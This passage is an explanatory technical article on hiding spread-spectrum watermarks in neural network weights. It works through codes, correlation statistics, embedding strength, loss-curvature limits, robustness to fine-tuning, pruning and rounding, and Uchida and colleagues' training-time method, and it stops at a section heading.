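# Spread-spectrum messages in neural network weights: codes, correlation and the choice of embedding strength

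## Weights, watermarks and spread-spectrum signals

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. Spread-spectrum watermarking hides a message in those weights. For each bit of the message, the network's owner adds a pattern of small positive and negative numbers to many of the weights. Anyone with the secret key to the pattern can later read the bit by comparing the weights with the pattern. The technique comes from radio engineering, where it lets a receiver pick a weak signal out of stronger noise. It was used to watermark images and audio before being applied to neural networks in 2017. The main difficulty is making the pattern strong enough to detect among the weights' own irregularities without degrading the network.

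### Weights as a carrier

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network produces the right outputs. For a large language model, the result is a file of billions of weights, most of them close to zero.

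Many different settings of a network's weights give nearly the same behaviour. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) explains that networks usually have more weights than their task requires. This leaves freedom in choosing the exact values. A single unit illustrates why small changes have little effect. Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each of size 1, and someone adds 0.001 to some of its weights and subtracts 0.001 from the others. If every change pushed the unit's sum the same way, the sum would move by 10. If the signs are unrelated to the inputs, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.1, which is 0.001 times the square root of 10,000.

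Rounding gives a practical measure of this tolerance. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared a coding model of 32 billion weights in its usual 16-bit form with a version that keeps about 4 bits per weight. The file shrank from 65.5 to 19.3 gigabytes. The share of programming problems solved at the first attempt changed by less than one percentage point on each of four benchmarks, rising on two and falling on two. But the tolerance has a limit. A one-bit version of another model, with 27 billion weights, scored 68.9% instead of 77.2% on one of the same benchmarks and 19.2% instead of 26.7% on another.

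Random noise resembles a hidden message more closely than rounding does. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to all the weights of language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and tested many noisy copies of each. Copies of the small models mostly lost accuracy. Many copies of the large models did better than the original on a given task, and the share that improved rose with model size. But copies that gained on one task tended to lose on others, so average accuracy can stay the same while particular skills change.

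Gan and Isola also selected the best noisy copies and had them vote on answers, which raised scores considerably. They took this as a sign that specialised models lie close to the original. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and offered a simpler explanation. By their analysis, a small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting the scores the model assigns to each candidate for the next word. They got similar gains on most tasks by adding random shifts directly to the scores of an unmodified model, with the same selection and voting. If they are right, a faint random pattern in the weights should leave most outputs unchanged and change those where two candidates were nearly tied.

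### What an owner asks of a mark

Training a large model takes data, computing power and expert work, but a customer or an intruder can copy the resulting file. A watermark is a message or signal that an owner puts into the model to show later where a copy came from. In *SEAL* (2025), a scheme for language models, the owner embeds an N-bit identifier before publication to protect against people who would claim the model as their own or resell it. The owner can also put a different message in each customer's copy, so that the message in a leaked copy points to the customer who leaked it.

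The watermark must not impair the model's performance. For an image classifier, this means an error rate close to that of an unmarked network. A language model has more abilities that could be damaged, and *SEAL* requires the watermark to preserve both its reasoning and its understanding of words and sentences.

The message must also survive ordinary changes to the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on new data), pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) and rounding, as above. Some people will try to remove the mark on purpose. For instance, someone who knows the method but lacks the key can write a second watermark over the first. Li and colleagues' standard for security is that destroying the mark should significantly reduce the model's quality. The key has to stay secret because anyone who holds it can find the pattern and subtract it.

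Capacity is the number of bits in the message. A mark that is only present or absent is enough to support a claim of ownership, while tracing a leak takes enough bits to tell the recipients apart. Finally, the test must not find marks in models that have none, a requirement that *VertMark* (2026) calls reliability. Li and colleagues note that a designer can easily reduce the probability of missing a mark in an unaltered model to zero. The probability of a false alarm never reaches zero, so the designer must estimate it and make it acceptably small.

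These demands conflict. A longer message needs either more weights or larger changes to them, so capacity trades off against both fidelity and robustness. Fidelity and robustness also trade off against each other, as the rounding experiment shows. An owner could write a message into the last binary digits of every weight with almost no loss of performance, but the next person to round the model to 4 bits would erase the message, also with almost no loss of performance. Podilchuk and Delp (2001) described the same dilemma for pictures and sound, where a mark in the insignificant part of the data is easy to hide but also easy to remove.

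Watermarking methods also differ in the access they need. White-box methods read the mark from inside the model, usually from the weights, and black-box methods detect it from the model's answers to queries. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) describes white-box verification as robust but criticizes its need for access to the weights, which an owner often lacks when a suspect model runs on somebody else's server. Many black-box schemes train the model to give an odd, prearranged response to a secret question. Watermarks in generated text are related, and show that a passage came from a certain model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that this is a different task from showing that a suspect service runs on a copy of the owner's model.

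### Spread spectrum in radio

A narrow radio signal is easy to find and easy to jam. Direct-sequence spread spectrum avoids both problems by making the signal wide and faint. The transmitter writes each bit as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a much faster sequence of +1s and −1s, called the spreading code. The code is pseudo-random, meaning that it looks like a series of coin tosses but anyone with the key can regenerate it. Engineers call its entries chips. The receiver correlates the received signal with the same code by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The sign of the sum gives the bit. Satellite navigation systems such as GPS work this way.

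This example uses eight chips, few enough to work through by hand. The transmitter is sending a 1, so it sends the code unchanged; for a 0 it would reverse every sign. The noise in the second row is often larger than the signal.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, as sent | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Noise | +2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | |
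| Received | +3 | 0 | −2 | +2 | −3 | 0 | +1 | −2 | |
| Received × code | +3 | 0 | −2 | +2 | +3 | 0 | +1 | +2 | **+9** |

No single position is reliable. The third has the wrong sign, and the second and sixth are zero. The sum is still clearly positive, at 9, so the receiver reads a 1. The signal contributes 8 of the 9, because each chip multiplied by itself gives +1. The noise contributes only 1, because the code's signs are unrelated to it and its parts largely cancel. If the transmitter had sent a 0 through the same noise, the sum would have been −8 + 1 = −7.

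A second sender can use the same band at the same time with a different code, say (+1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1). The two codes are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. If the second sender transmits a 0 while the first transmits its 1, the band, including the noise from the table, carries (+2, −1, −1, +1, −4, +1, +2, −1). Correlating with the first code still gives +9, so the second sender has not disturbed the first. Correlating with the second code gives −3, which correctly reads as a 0, but with a smaller margin because the noise happens to match this code more closely. Some mobile phone networks used this method, called code-division multiple access, to separate their users.

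At most eight codes of length eight can all be orthogonal to one another. With more senders, or with codes drawn at random, correlating with one code leaves a remainder from the others. If the last chip of the second code were +1 instead of −1, the two codes would correlate to −2, and every bit from the second sender would shift the first sender's sum up or down by 2. In a watermark of many bits, this remainder is the cross-code interference, the noise that the other bits' codes add when one bit is read.

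The receiver must also align its code with the signal. Suppose the eight chips of the first code arrive one place late, with the last chip wrapped round to the front and no noise. The sum is then −4, so the receiver reads a 0 where the sender sent a 1.

All of this carries over to a network, with positions in the list of weights replacing moments in time. The network's own weights, called the host weights, replace the radio noise, and the disturbance they cause is called host interference. The spreading length R is the number of weights that carry one bit, and the gain γ is the amount by which the bit's code changes each of them. The sum that the reader computes is the correlation statistic y. The faint pattern does little harm to the network because each unit multiplies the changes by inputs unrelated to the code, so they mostly cancel. The owner can still read the pattern because multiplying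 the changes by the code itself makes them all add in the same direction. Losing alignment is as damaging here as in radio, and it can happen when somebody reorders a model's weights.

### Pictures, sound and the strength of the mark

The idea moved from radio to stored media in the 1990s. Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1997), in *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia*, treated a picture as the radio band and the watermark as the signal. As Podilchuk and Delp summarise the scheme, the owner first breaks the picture down into components that run from coarse to fine patterns. The mark is a sequence W of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and it goes into the coarse components, which matter most to the eye. Each of these components, S, becomes

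X = S(1 + αW).

The scaling parameter α sets the strength of the watermark. The recommended value of 0.1 changes a component by about a tenth of its size, as a compromise between keeping the mark invisible and helping it survive. Placing the mark in the coarse components was meant to resolve the dilemma about insignificant data, because an attacker cannot drown out the mark there without ruining the picture.

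To test a suspect picture, the owner uses the stored original to extract an estimate Ŵ of the mark, multiplies Ŵ by W entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the length of Ŵ (the square root of the sum of its squares). For an unrelated picture the result follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 5 would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. The method's patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data* (Google Patents), suggests a mark of some 1,000 numbers and reports detection well above chance after the picture was printed, photocopied and rescanned. According to the patent, an owner who uses four times as many components can halve the change to each one and keep the same resistance to noise. This rule applies equally to weights.

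Kirovski and Malvar (2003), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, used a method closer to the eight-chip example. They multiplied chips of +1 and −1 by a fixed amplitude and added them to the frequency content of a recording. Their detector correlates the recording with the code and compares the result with a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed marks. A larger amplitude makes detection more reliable, but it also makes the mark easier to hear.

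Their detector also works without the original recording. This is blind extraction, which for a network means reading the message from the marked weights and the key alone. In the reference-based test of Cox and colleagues, the owner first subtracts a stored copy of the unmarked data, which removes the host interference. Li and colleagues held in their survey that this distinction does not apply to neural networks. In their view, an owner has to embed the mark during training because the effect of altering finished weights would be hard to estimate, and a mark embedded during training leaves no unmarked original to subtract. Later systems do add marks to finished networks, and their owners can use either method.

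Cox and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. In a message of many bits, one misread bit can turn one customer's number into another's. An error-correcting code adds extra bits, calculated from the message, that let the reader restore it when some bits are wrong. The simplest such code repeats every bit three times and takes a majority vote, while practical codes correct errors with fewer extra bits. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), a black-box scheme, uses error correction to recover a model's identity when later changes to the model have flipped some bits and lost others. The extra bits take up room in the weights and count towards the payload P, the total number of bits that the owner embeds.

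## A worked example: 100 bits in a million weights

Suppose an owner wants to write a 100-bit message into one million weights of a finished network. The weights have a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.05. The owner wants a detection margin d of 5, meaning that the expected signal for each bit is five times the standard deviation of its noise. The owner needs to find the weakest pattern that meets this target and the strongest that the network tolerates. The network is hypothetical, and every figure without a named source is calculated, not measured.

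### Writing and reading a bit

The owner writes each bit bᵢ as +1 or −1. For each bit the secret key generates a spreading code cᵢ, a list of R = 1,000,000 random signs, one for each weight. All P = 100 codes cover the same weights, so their patterns lie on top of one another. The marked weights are

w′ = w + γ Σ bᵢcᵢ,

where w is the list of host weights, γ is the gain and the sum runs over all the bits. Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues (2022), in *TATTOOED*, apply this rule to real networks. Each weight moves by γ times a sum of 100 random signs, which usually lies between −20 and +20.

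To read bit i blindly, the owner computes the correlation statistic yᵢ = cᵢ·w′. The dot stands for correlation, as in the eight-chip example. Putting in the formula for w′ gives

yᵢ = γRbᵢ + cᵢ·w + γ Σ bₖ(cᵢ·cₖ),

where the last sum runs over the other P − 1 bits.

The signal is γRbᵢ, because a code correlated with itself gives R. The host interference, cᵢ·w, is the sum of a million weights with random signs, so it has mean zero and variance Rσ². This holds whatever pattern the weights follow, because the randomness comes from the code. The last term is the cross-code interference. Verdú and Shamai (1999) worked out the statistics of random codes for mobile radio in *Spectral Efficiency of CDMA with Random Spreading*. In the units used here, the correlation between two such codes has variance R, and its distribution approaches a bell curve as the codes get longer. The P − 1 other codes, each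 scaled by γ, therefore add a variance of γ²R(P − 1).

Dividing the signal by the standard deviation of all the noise gives the margin:

d = γR / √(Rσ² + γ²R(P − 1)) = γ√R / √(σ² + γ²(P − 1)).

With γ = 0.00025, the signal is 250. The standard deviation is 50 for the host interference and 2.5 for the cross-code interference, so nearly all the noise comes from the network's own weights. The margin is 5 standard deviations of the noise.

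The owner misreads a bit when the noise is larger than the signal and has the opposite sign. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability of this is Q(d), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above d. For d = 5 this is about 1 in 3.5 million, so the chance of any error among the 100 bits is about 1 in 35,000. In an unmarked network, each bit has a 50% chance of matching the message, so the chance that 90 or more of the 100 match is about 1 in 65 quadrillion.

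The bell curve is an approximation, and Morrow, in *Bit-to-bit error dependence in direct-sequence spread spectrum...*, showed that it can understate the error rate by several orders of magnitude when a few unsynchronised radio senders share a channel. Weights are a more favourable case, since the positions line up exactly and a million separate terms make up the noise. The danger is a handful of very large weights, because in this example a single weight of size 50 would add as much host variance as all the others together. An owner can limit their effect by clipping extreme values before correlating.

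Other ways of reducing the host variance also help. Kirovski and Malvar filtered large, smooth variations out of a recording before reading the mark, which cut the variance almost fourfold. This has the same effect on d as using almost four times as many positions.

### The least gain

Solving the formula for γ gives the weakest pattern that reaches a chosen margin:

γ = dσ / √(R − d²(P − 1)).

The relative perturbation ρ compares the whole added signal with the weights. The sum of P random signs has standard deviation √P, so ρ = γ√P/σ. For small payloads this is close to

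ρ ≈ d√(P/R).

The weights' own size σ has dropped out, leaving only the margin and the number of bits per weight. At a margin of 5 the million weights give these values:

| Bits (P) | Least gain (γ) | Relative perturbation (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00025 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.00025 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.00029 | 58% |
| 30,000 | 0.00050 | 173% |
| above 40,000 | none | – |

Embedding a 100-bit message disturbs the weights less than rounding them to four bits. Four-bit rounding with evenly spaced levels, worked out below, disturbs the weights by about 11% of σ, roughly as much as a 460-bit message would.

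At 10,000 bits the added signal is more than half as large as the weights. From about 40,000 bits, no gain γ is large enough to bring d to 5, because a larger γ strengthens the other bits' codes as much as the signal. For any γ, d cannot exceed √(R/(P − 1)), which falls below 5 when P − 1 exceeds R/25.

That ceiling assumes a margin of 5 on every bit, but error correction allows a smaller one. A standard BCH code, for instance, encodes the 100 bits as 224 and corrects up to 18 errors among them. At a margin of 2, about five of the 224 bits come out wrong, and decoding fails about once in a million attempts. The coded message is more reliable than the uncoded one, even though ρ falls from 5% to 3%.

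Verdú and Shamai reached a similar conclusion for radio. If the receiver correlates one code at a time, it is best to use heavy error correction and spread each coded bit as little as possible. Their theoretical maximum for such a receiver is 0.72 bits per chip, compared with 0.04 bits per weight at the 40,000-bit ceiling. But reaching 0.72 requires a signal much stronger than the noise, and here the noise is the network's own weights, which a signal that strong would overwhelm.

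### The greatest gain

The upper limit depends on how the network's loss responds to the added pattern. The loss L is the measure of error that training reduces. For a language model it is usually the average surprise at the next word. Write δ for the whole added pattern, γ Σ bᵢcᵢ. For small changes,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each weight. The expression δᵀHδ is the sum of Hⱼₖδⱼδₖ over every pair of weights j and k.

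At a minimum of the loss all the slopes are zero and the middle term vanishes. Training rarely ends exactly at a minimum, but the term still averages zero over random patterns, as *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) notes for Gaussian noise. In the last term, the changes to two different weights have unrelated signs, so their product also averages zero. Only the diagonal of H remains, where δⱼ² averages γ²P. The expected rise in the loss is therefore

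½γ²P·tr(H),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal. Li, Li and Zhan (2024), in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, derive the same expression for Gaussian noise.

An owner can estimate the trace without writing out H, which would have about 280 trillion entries for a single layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. The owner draws a random list v of +1s and −1s, computes vᵀHv and averages the result over several draws. The expected value is tr(H) because, as above, only the diagonal terms remain. *PyHessian* (2019) provides software for this, and *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) uses the same identity on the layers of language models. Since v has the same form as a spreading code, each draw also estimates the harm from embedding one bit.

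If the owner accepts a rise of at most ε in the loss, the greatest gain is √(2ε/(P·tr(H))). A usable gain exists when this is at least as large as the least gain. Combining the two formulas gives a limit on the payload:

P ≤ (R/d²) · ε / (ε + ½σ²tr(H)), approximately.

The factor R/d² is the ceiling of 40,000 from above. The fraction shrinks it when the loss curves steeply or the tolerance is small.

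The two formulas have another consequence. For a small payload γ² is about d²σ²/R, so the expected rise at the least gain is about

½Pd²σ² · tr(H)/R.

The last factor is the average curvature per weight. Spreading a bit over more weights makes each change smaller but requires more changes, so the expected harm stays the same unless the additional weights have lower curvature. The harm grows in proportion to the number of bits. An owner therefore gains most by choosing small weights that have little effect on the loss when changed. Small weights also lower the host noise. Longer codes still help with large payloads because they reduce cross-code interference. They also keep each change small enough for the expansion to hold.

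### Where the expansion fails

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how the loss rises in practice by training a GPT-2 language model with 127 million weights and adding Gaussian noise to them. The loss without noise was 3.05. The bottom row of the table extrapolates from the rise at 0.010 using the square law that the expansion predicts.

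| Noise per weight | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rise in loss | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.57 |
| Square law | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The square law holds up to a standard deviation of about 0.010, but at 0.025 the measured rise is three times the prediction. The figures up to 0.010 imply a trace of about 1,600 for the whole model. If the million weights had the same average curvature, their share of the trace would be about 12.6, and the 100-bit message would raise the loss by about 0.00004. An owner who tolerated a rise of 0.01 could in theory raise γ to 0.004, sixteen times the minimum, but the pattern would then have a standard deviation of 0.04, well outside the range where the square law held. Keeping the standard deviation to 0.010 limits γ to 0.001, which still gives a margin of almost 20.

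Very small patterns depart from the average in a different way, because the curvature has so little effect that the leftover slope can determine whether the loss rises or falls. Li, Li and Zhan drew 100 random patterns for each of several image classifiers. With noise of 0.001 per weight, the loss fell about as often as it rose, and at 0.01 it almost always rose. The example's pattern, at 0.0025, is between these two sizes.

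A model's ability can also fall suddenly while its loss rises smoothly. Chen and colleagues added noise to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, and tested it on programming problems. It scored 0.88 without noise, 0.83 at a noise level of 0.0025, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. They describe the region around the trained weights as a basin with steep sides, within which performance is nearly level. In their tests, the basin was wider for larger models, and narrower for programming than for general knowledge. An owner should therefore test the marked model on its hardest tasks as well as computing the loss.

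The averages apply only to patterns unrelated to the network. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most harmful change of a given size, and even a small change in that direction destroyed every ability they tested. A secret random code is almost certain to miss such directions, but an embedding rule that depends on the network's structure might hit one.

An owner who controls training can also raise the upper limit. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of the GPT-2 model with random noise in its weights throughout training. Its loss without test noise was slightly worse, at 3.11, but test noise of 0.020 raised its loss by 0.08, compared with 0.63 for the ordinary model.

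The standards organisation MPAI measured the trade-off for a related watermark. Its detector multiplies a layer's averaged weights by a secret matrix, which can consist of +1s and −1s, and takes the sign of each result, so it too reads by correlation. The owner embeds the message during training, and the strength λ sets how much the watermark counts in the training objective. It is not the gain γ, but it plays a similar part. MPAI tested two image classifiers:

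| Strength (λ) | VGG16: change in accuracy | VGG16: bit error rate | ResNet8: change in accuracy | ResNet8: bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.14 | 7% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| 1 | 11% | 0 | 7% | 0 |

The lower limit on embedding strength is clear, because the message is unreliable at 0.001 and free of errors at 0.01. The upper limit is much less clear. The accuracy figures are relative changes that don't show whether accuracy rose or fell, and the changes at the lowest strength are as large as those at most higher strengths. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain most of these changes, though the one for VGG16 at the highest strength stands out.

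### Random and orthogonal codes

Orthogonal codes have no cross-code interference, since cᵢ·cₖ is zero for any two of them. Walsh–Hadamard codes are the usual choice. They are the rows of a table that starts as a single +1. Each step places two copies of the table side by side, then repeats the pair underneath with the signs of the right-hand copy reversed. This doubles the table's width and height and keeps its rows orthogonal. Twenty steps give 1,048,576 codes, each with that many entries, so the owner would use slightly more than a million weights.

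With orthogonal codes, the minimum gain is dσ/√R, whatever the number of bits. For 100 bits this lowers γ by only about 0.1%, too little to justify the extra work. For 10,000 bits, ρ falls from 58% to 50%. At 40,000 bits, where random codes fail, orthogonal codes still work, but the pattern must be as large as the weights, so a payload of this size can still harm the network.

Anyone can generate plain Walsh–Hadamard codes and quickly test all million rows. The codes are also regular, and one row is all +1s, so they can line up with regularities in the weights and pick up far more host interference than a random code would. Multiplying every row by the same secret sequence of random signs solves both problems. The rows stay orthogonal because the secret signs cancel when any two rows are multiplied together.

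Pruning a random fraction q of the weights to zero also weakens orthogonality, because the surviving parts of two orthogonal codes no longer cancel exactly. Their interference variance is q times that of random codes on the same surviving weights, so the advantage of orthogonal codes is large after light pruning but shrinks to almost nothing as q approaches 1.

A better reader can get nearly the same result with random codes. The owner knows every code, so they can calculate how much each one leaks into the others and solve for all the bits together. This method, which radio engineers call a decorrelator, eliminates interference between codes but slightly amplifies the host noise. Verdú and Shamai's results for long random codes imply that its margin is about √(1 − P/R) times that of orthogonal codes, a loss of half a percent for 10,000 bits. The owner can also compensate for the interference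 when writing the message. In *Optimization of Multibit Watermarking*, Mayer adjusts the energy of each sequence to offset both the other sequences and the host.

For a short message, independent random codes decoded by simple correlation are good enough. Host interference is the larger problem. Malvar and Florencio (2003), in *Improved Spread Spectrum*, showed that an embedder who takes the host weights into account can stop them from acting as noise.

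### Reading with the original weights

In reference-based extraction, subtracting the stored original removes the host interference:

yᵢ = cᵢ·(w′ − w) = γRbᵢ + γ Σ bₖ(cᵢ·cₖ).

Both remaining terms contain γ, so it cancels out of the margin:

d = √(R/(P − 1)).

In the example, d rises from 5 to about 100. A weaker pattern could be read just as well if nobody changed the weights. With orthogonal codes, there would be no noise.

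Numerical precision limits how small the changes to the weights can be. One common 16-bit format, bfloat16, stores numbers near 0.05 in steps of about 0.00024. If the total change to a weight is less than half a step, rounding restores the old value when the file is saved. The 100-bit pattern typically changes a weight by about ten steps, so it survives rounding.

Above that floor, the gain needed depends on later changes to the model. If they add noise with standard deviation τ to each weight, τ replaces σ in the formula for the minimum gain. With τ = 0.0018, the size of a real fine-tuning change discussed below, a margin of 5 needs a γ of about 0.000009. This is 1/27 of the gain needed for blind extraction, and ρ is less than 0.2%.

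However, reference-based extraction makes the evidence harder to defend. Given any model, a dishonest claimant can invent codes and a message, subtract γ Σ bᵢcᵢ from the weights and present the result as the "original". Subtracting this false original from the model reveals the claimant's message perfectly. The owner therefore has to prove that the stored copy existed before the dispute, for example with a dated cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Blind extraction avoids this forgery, though the owner should still be able to show that the key was not invented later.

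### Noise, pruning and rounding

Changes that somebody makes without knowing the key act as more random noise. Fine-tuning is the simplest case. If it moves the weights by τ on average (as a root mean square), the blind margin becomes

d = γ√R / √(σ² + τ² + γ²(P − 1)).

Chen and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. Dividing the total distances they report by the square root of the number of weights gives an average change per weight. One pass over Alpaca, a small set of instructions, changed each weight by about 0.00004 on average. An official version with much more training differed from the base model by about 0.0018 per weight. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that they treat as separately pre-trained, differed by only about 0.022.

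Changes of these sizes would hardly affect blind extraction in the example, where the host weights already contribute noise of 0.05. A change of 0.0018 leaves the margin at 5.0, and one of 0.022 lowers it to 4.6. The effect is small because the owner must already embed the pattern strongly enough to be read over the host's own noise.

If the pattern has raised the loss, fine-tuning tends to undo it, so the changes from fine-tuning are not entirely random. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, each step removes about η·tr(H)/R of a bit's signal on average. With the GPT-2 curvature and η = 0.01, ten thousand steps would remove about 0.1%. Weights with much higher curvature would lose more of the signal, which is another reason to avoid them.

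Random pruning sets a fraction q of the weights to zero. This multiplies both the signal and the noise variance by 1 − q, so the blind margin shrinks by a factor of √(1 − q). Removing half the weights reduces the margin from 5 to 3.5, which gives about one misread bit in 5,000. Removing 90% reduces it to 1.6, and about 6 of the 100 bits are misread.

Pruning the smallest weights, the usual method, does less harm to the message because small weights contribute little signal or noise to the correlation. If the weights follow a bell curve, setting the smallest half to zero removes only 7% of both the signal and the noise variance. The margin is still 4.8, and after removing the smallest 90% it is still 3.3.

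Pruning can weaken reference-based extraction if the owner includes the pruned weights. Subtracting the original weight from zero leaves its negative, which brings back the host interference. After random pruning of 90% of the weights, the margin would be about 0.5, worse than with blind extraction. Leaving out the zeroed positions raises it to 32.

Rounding moves each weight to the nearest of a set of levels a distance Δ apart. The rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −Δ/2 and +Δ/2, so their variance is Δ²/12. Four bits give 16 levels, so over a range of ±3σ the step Δ is 6σ/16, or 0.375σ. The errors then add about 1.2% to the variance of the weights, which lowers the blind margin from 5.00 to 4.97.

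The correlation survives rounding, even though the rounding step is 0.019, 75 times the gain γ, because it depends on averages over a million weights. The host weights lie at all positions between the levels, so a few are always close to the point where rounding switches from down to up. Adding γ to a group of weights pushes about 1 in 75 of them over that point, and each of those moves by a full step of 75γ, so the average shift is still γ.

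The Δ²/12 rule fails for very coarse rounding, but the message may still be readable. If somebody keeps only the sign of each weight, and the weights follow a bell curve, a similar calculation shows that the margin shrinks by a factor of √(2/π), or about 0.8, to 4.0. The error rate is then about 1 bit in 30,000.

The table below lists the margins for the 100-bit message at γ = 0.00025. The pruning is random, and the owner leaves out the zeroed weights.

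| Change to the marked weights | Blind extraction | Reference-based extraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning, 0.0018 per weight | 5.0 | 81 |
| Fine-tuning, 0.022 per weight | 4.6 | 11 |
| Pruning of 50% | 3.5 | 71 |
| Pruning of 90% | 1.6 | 32 |
| Rounding to four bits | 5.0 | 42 |

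## Uchida and colleagues: training the message into the weights

The worked example started from a finished network and a gain chosen in advance. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the first watermark for network weights, instead made the message a second goal of training, so that the network learned its task and its watermark together. A longer version, *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), added error rates for long messages and tests of deliberate attacks.

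### The message as a training goal

Uchida and colleagues embed the mark in one convolutional layer of an image classifier. Such a layer scans its input with small filters, each a block of weights. Reordering the filters doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The scheme therefore averages the weights at each position across all the filters, because these averages stay the same when the filters are reordered. The layer used most in the experiments has 64 filters of 576 weights each, which gives 576 averages, written w̄.

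The secret key is a matrix X with a row for each bit and a column for each average. Row Xⱼ is the spreading code for bit j, and the correlation statistic is

yⱼ = Xⱼ·w̄.

The owner reads a 1 if yⱼ is zero or more and a 0 if it is negative. This is blind extraction.

Each average is taken over 64 weights, so yⱼ equals the correlation of all 36,864 weights with a code that repeats each entry 64 times, divided by 64. The repetition keeps host interference low, as a long code would, but it does not reduce cross-code interference, because two codes can still differ in at most 576 entries before repetition.

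During training, a sigmoid function turns each statistic into an estimate of the bit, between 0 and 1:

b̂ⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−yⱼ)).

A statistic of 0 gives an estimate of 0.5, and a statistic of 5 gives 0.993. The embedding loss measures how far the estimates are from the message, whose bits bⱼ are here 1 or 0:

L_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log b̂ⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − b̂ⱼ)].

This is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. If the bit is a 1, an estimate of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss and an estimate of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training then minimises

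L = L₀ + λL_R,

where L₀ is the loss for the network's own task and λ sets the weight of the message. Engineers call an added term of this kind a regulariser. Normally a classifier's inputs are fixed and its weights change. Here X is the classifier and stays fixed, while its inputs, the network's weights, change until X classifies them as the message.

### One gradient step

The slope of L_R with respect to yⱼ is b̂ⱼ − bⱼ, and the slope of yⱼ with respect to the averages is the code Xⱼ itself. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore adds

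ηλ Σⱼ (bⱼ − b̂ⱼ)Xⱼ

to the averages, on top of the usual step for the task. (Because of the averaging, the actual movement is 1/64 of this, which only rescales η.) A 1 adds a multiple of its code and a 0 subtracts one, so the sum has the same form as the pattern in the worked example.

The eight-chip code from the radio example shows the effect on a single bit. Suppose the bit is a 1 but its statistic starts at −0.4, so the owner would read a 0. The estimate b̂ is 0.40. With ηλ = 0.1, the step adds 0.06 times the code to the eight weights. Each chip contributes 0.06 to the statistic, which rises by 0.48, from −0.4 to 0.08, and the owner now reads a 1. The next step adds 0.048 times the code. Once the statistic reaches 3, a step adds only 0.005 times the code.

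The size of each push thus depends on how badly the bit still reads. The rule in the worked example gave every bit the same gain, whatever the host weights were. Training pushes hardest on the bits that the host weights or the other codes hold on the wrong side, so it is a form of host-aware embedding. (Quantising the projections, a later method, is another.)

Uchida and colleagues read all 256 bits correctly because training had corrected those that would otherwise have been misread. Li and colleagues attribute the error-free reading of overlapping bits to the near-orthogonality of the rows of X, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If an owner simply added 256 random codes of length 576 with equal gain, the cross-code interference alone would limit the margin to √(576/255), or 1.5, and about 17 of the 256 bits would be read incorrectly.

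### How λ and training time replace the gain

Early in training, while the estimates are near one half, k steps add about ηλk/2 times each code, again divided by the number of filters. This quantity takes the place of γ, and doubling λ has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. The pattern grows more slowly later, because a bit that is already read correctly adds little and the task's gradient opposes the pattern.

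Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020), in *Adam and the Ants*, calculated this growth for FFDNet, a network that removes noise from photographs. They embedded 256 bits by fine-tuning an already trained network, using a layer whose 82,944 weights are averaged to give 864 values. With orthogonal codes, λ = 20 and a step size of one millionth, they stopped as soon as they could read every bit correctly, after 98,510 steps. Their formula predicted a variance of 0.001193 for the marked weights, and they measured 0.001192.

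The same formula puts the pattern's standard deviation at about 16% of the original weights' standard deviation, and the signal at about 2.9 times the standard deviation of the host interference. The stopping rule should produce roughly this signal, because the worst of 256 random interferences is typically about 2.8 standard deviations, and the last bit becomes correct when the signal passes that level. An owner who wants a margin against later damage has to train beyond this point.

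### Three kinds of key

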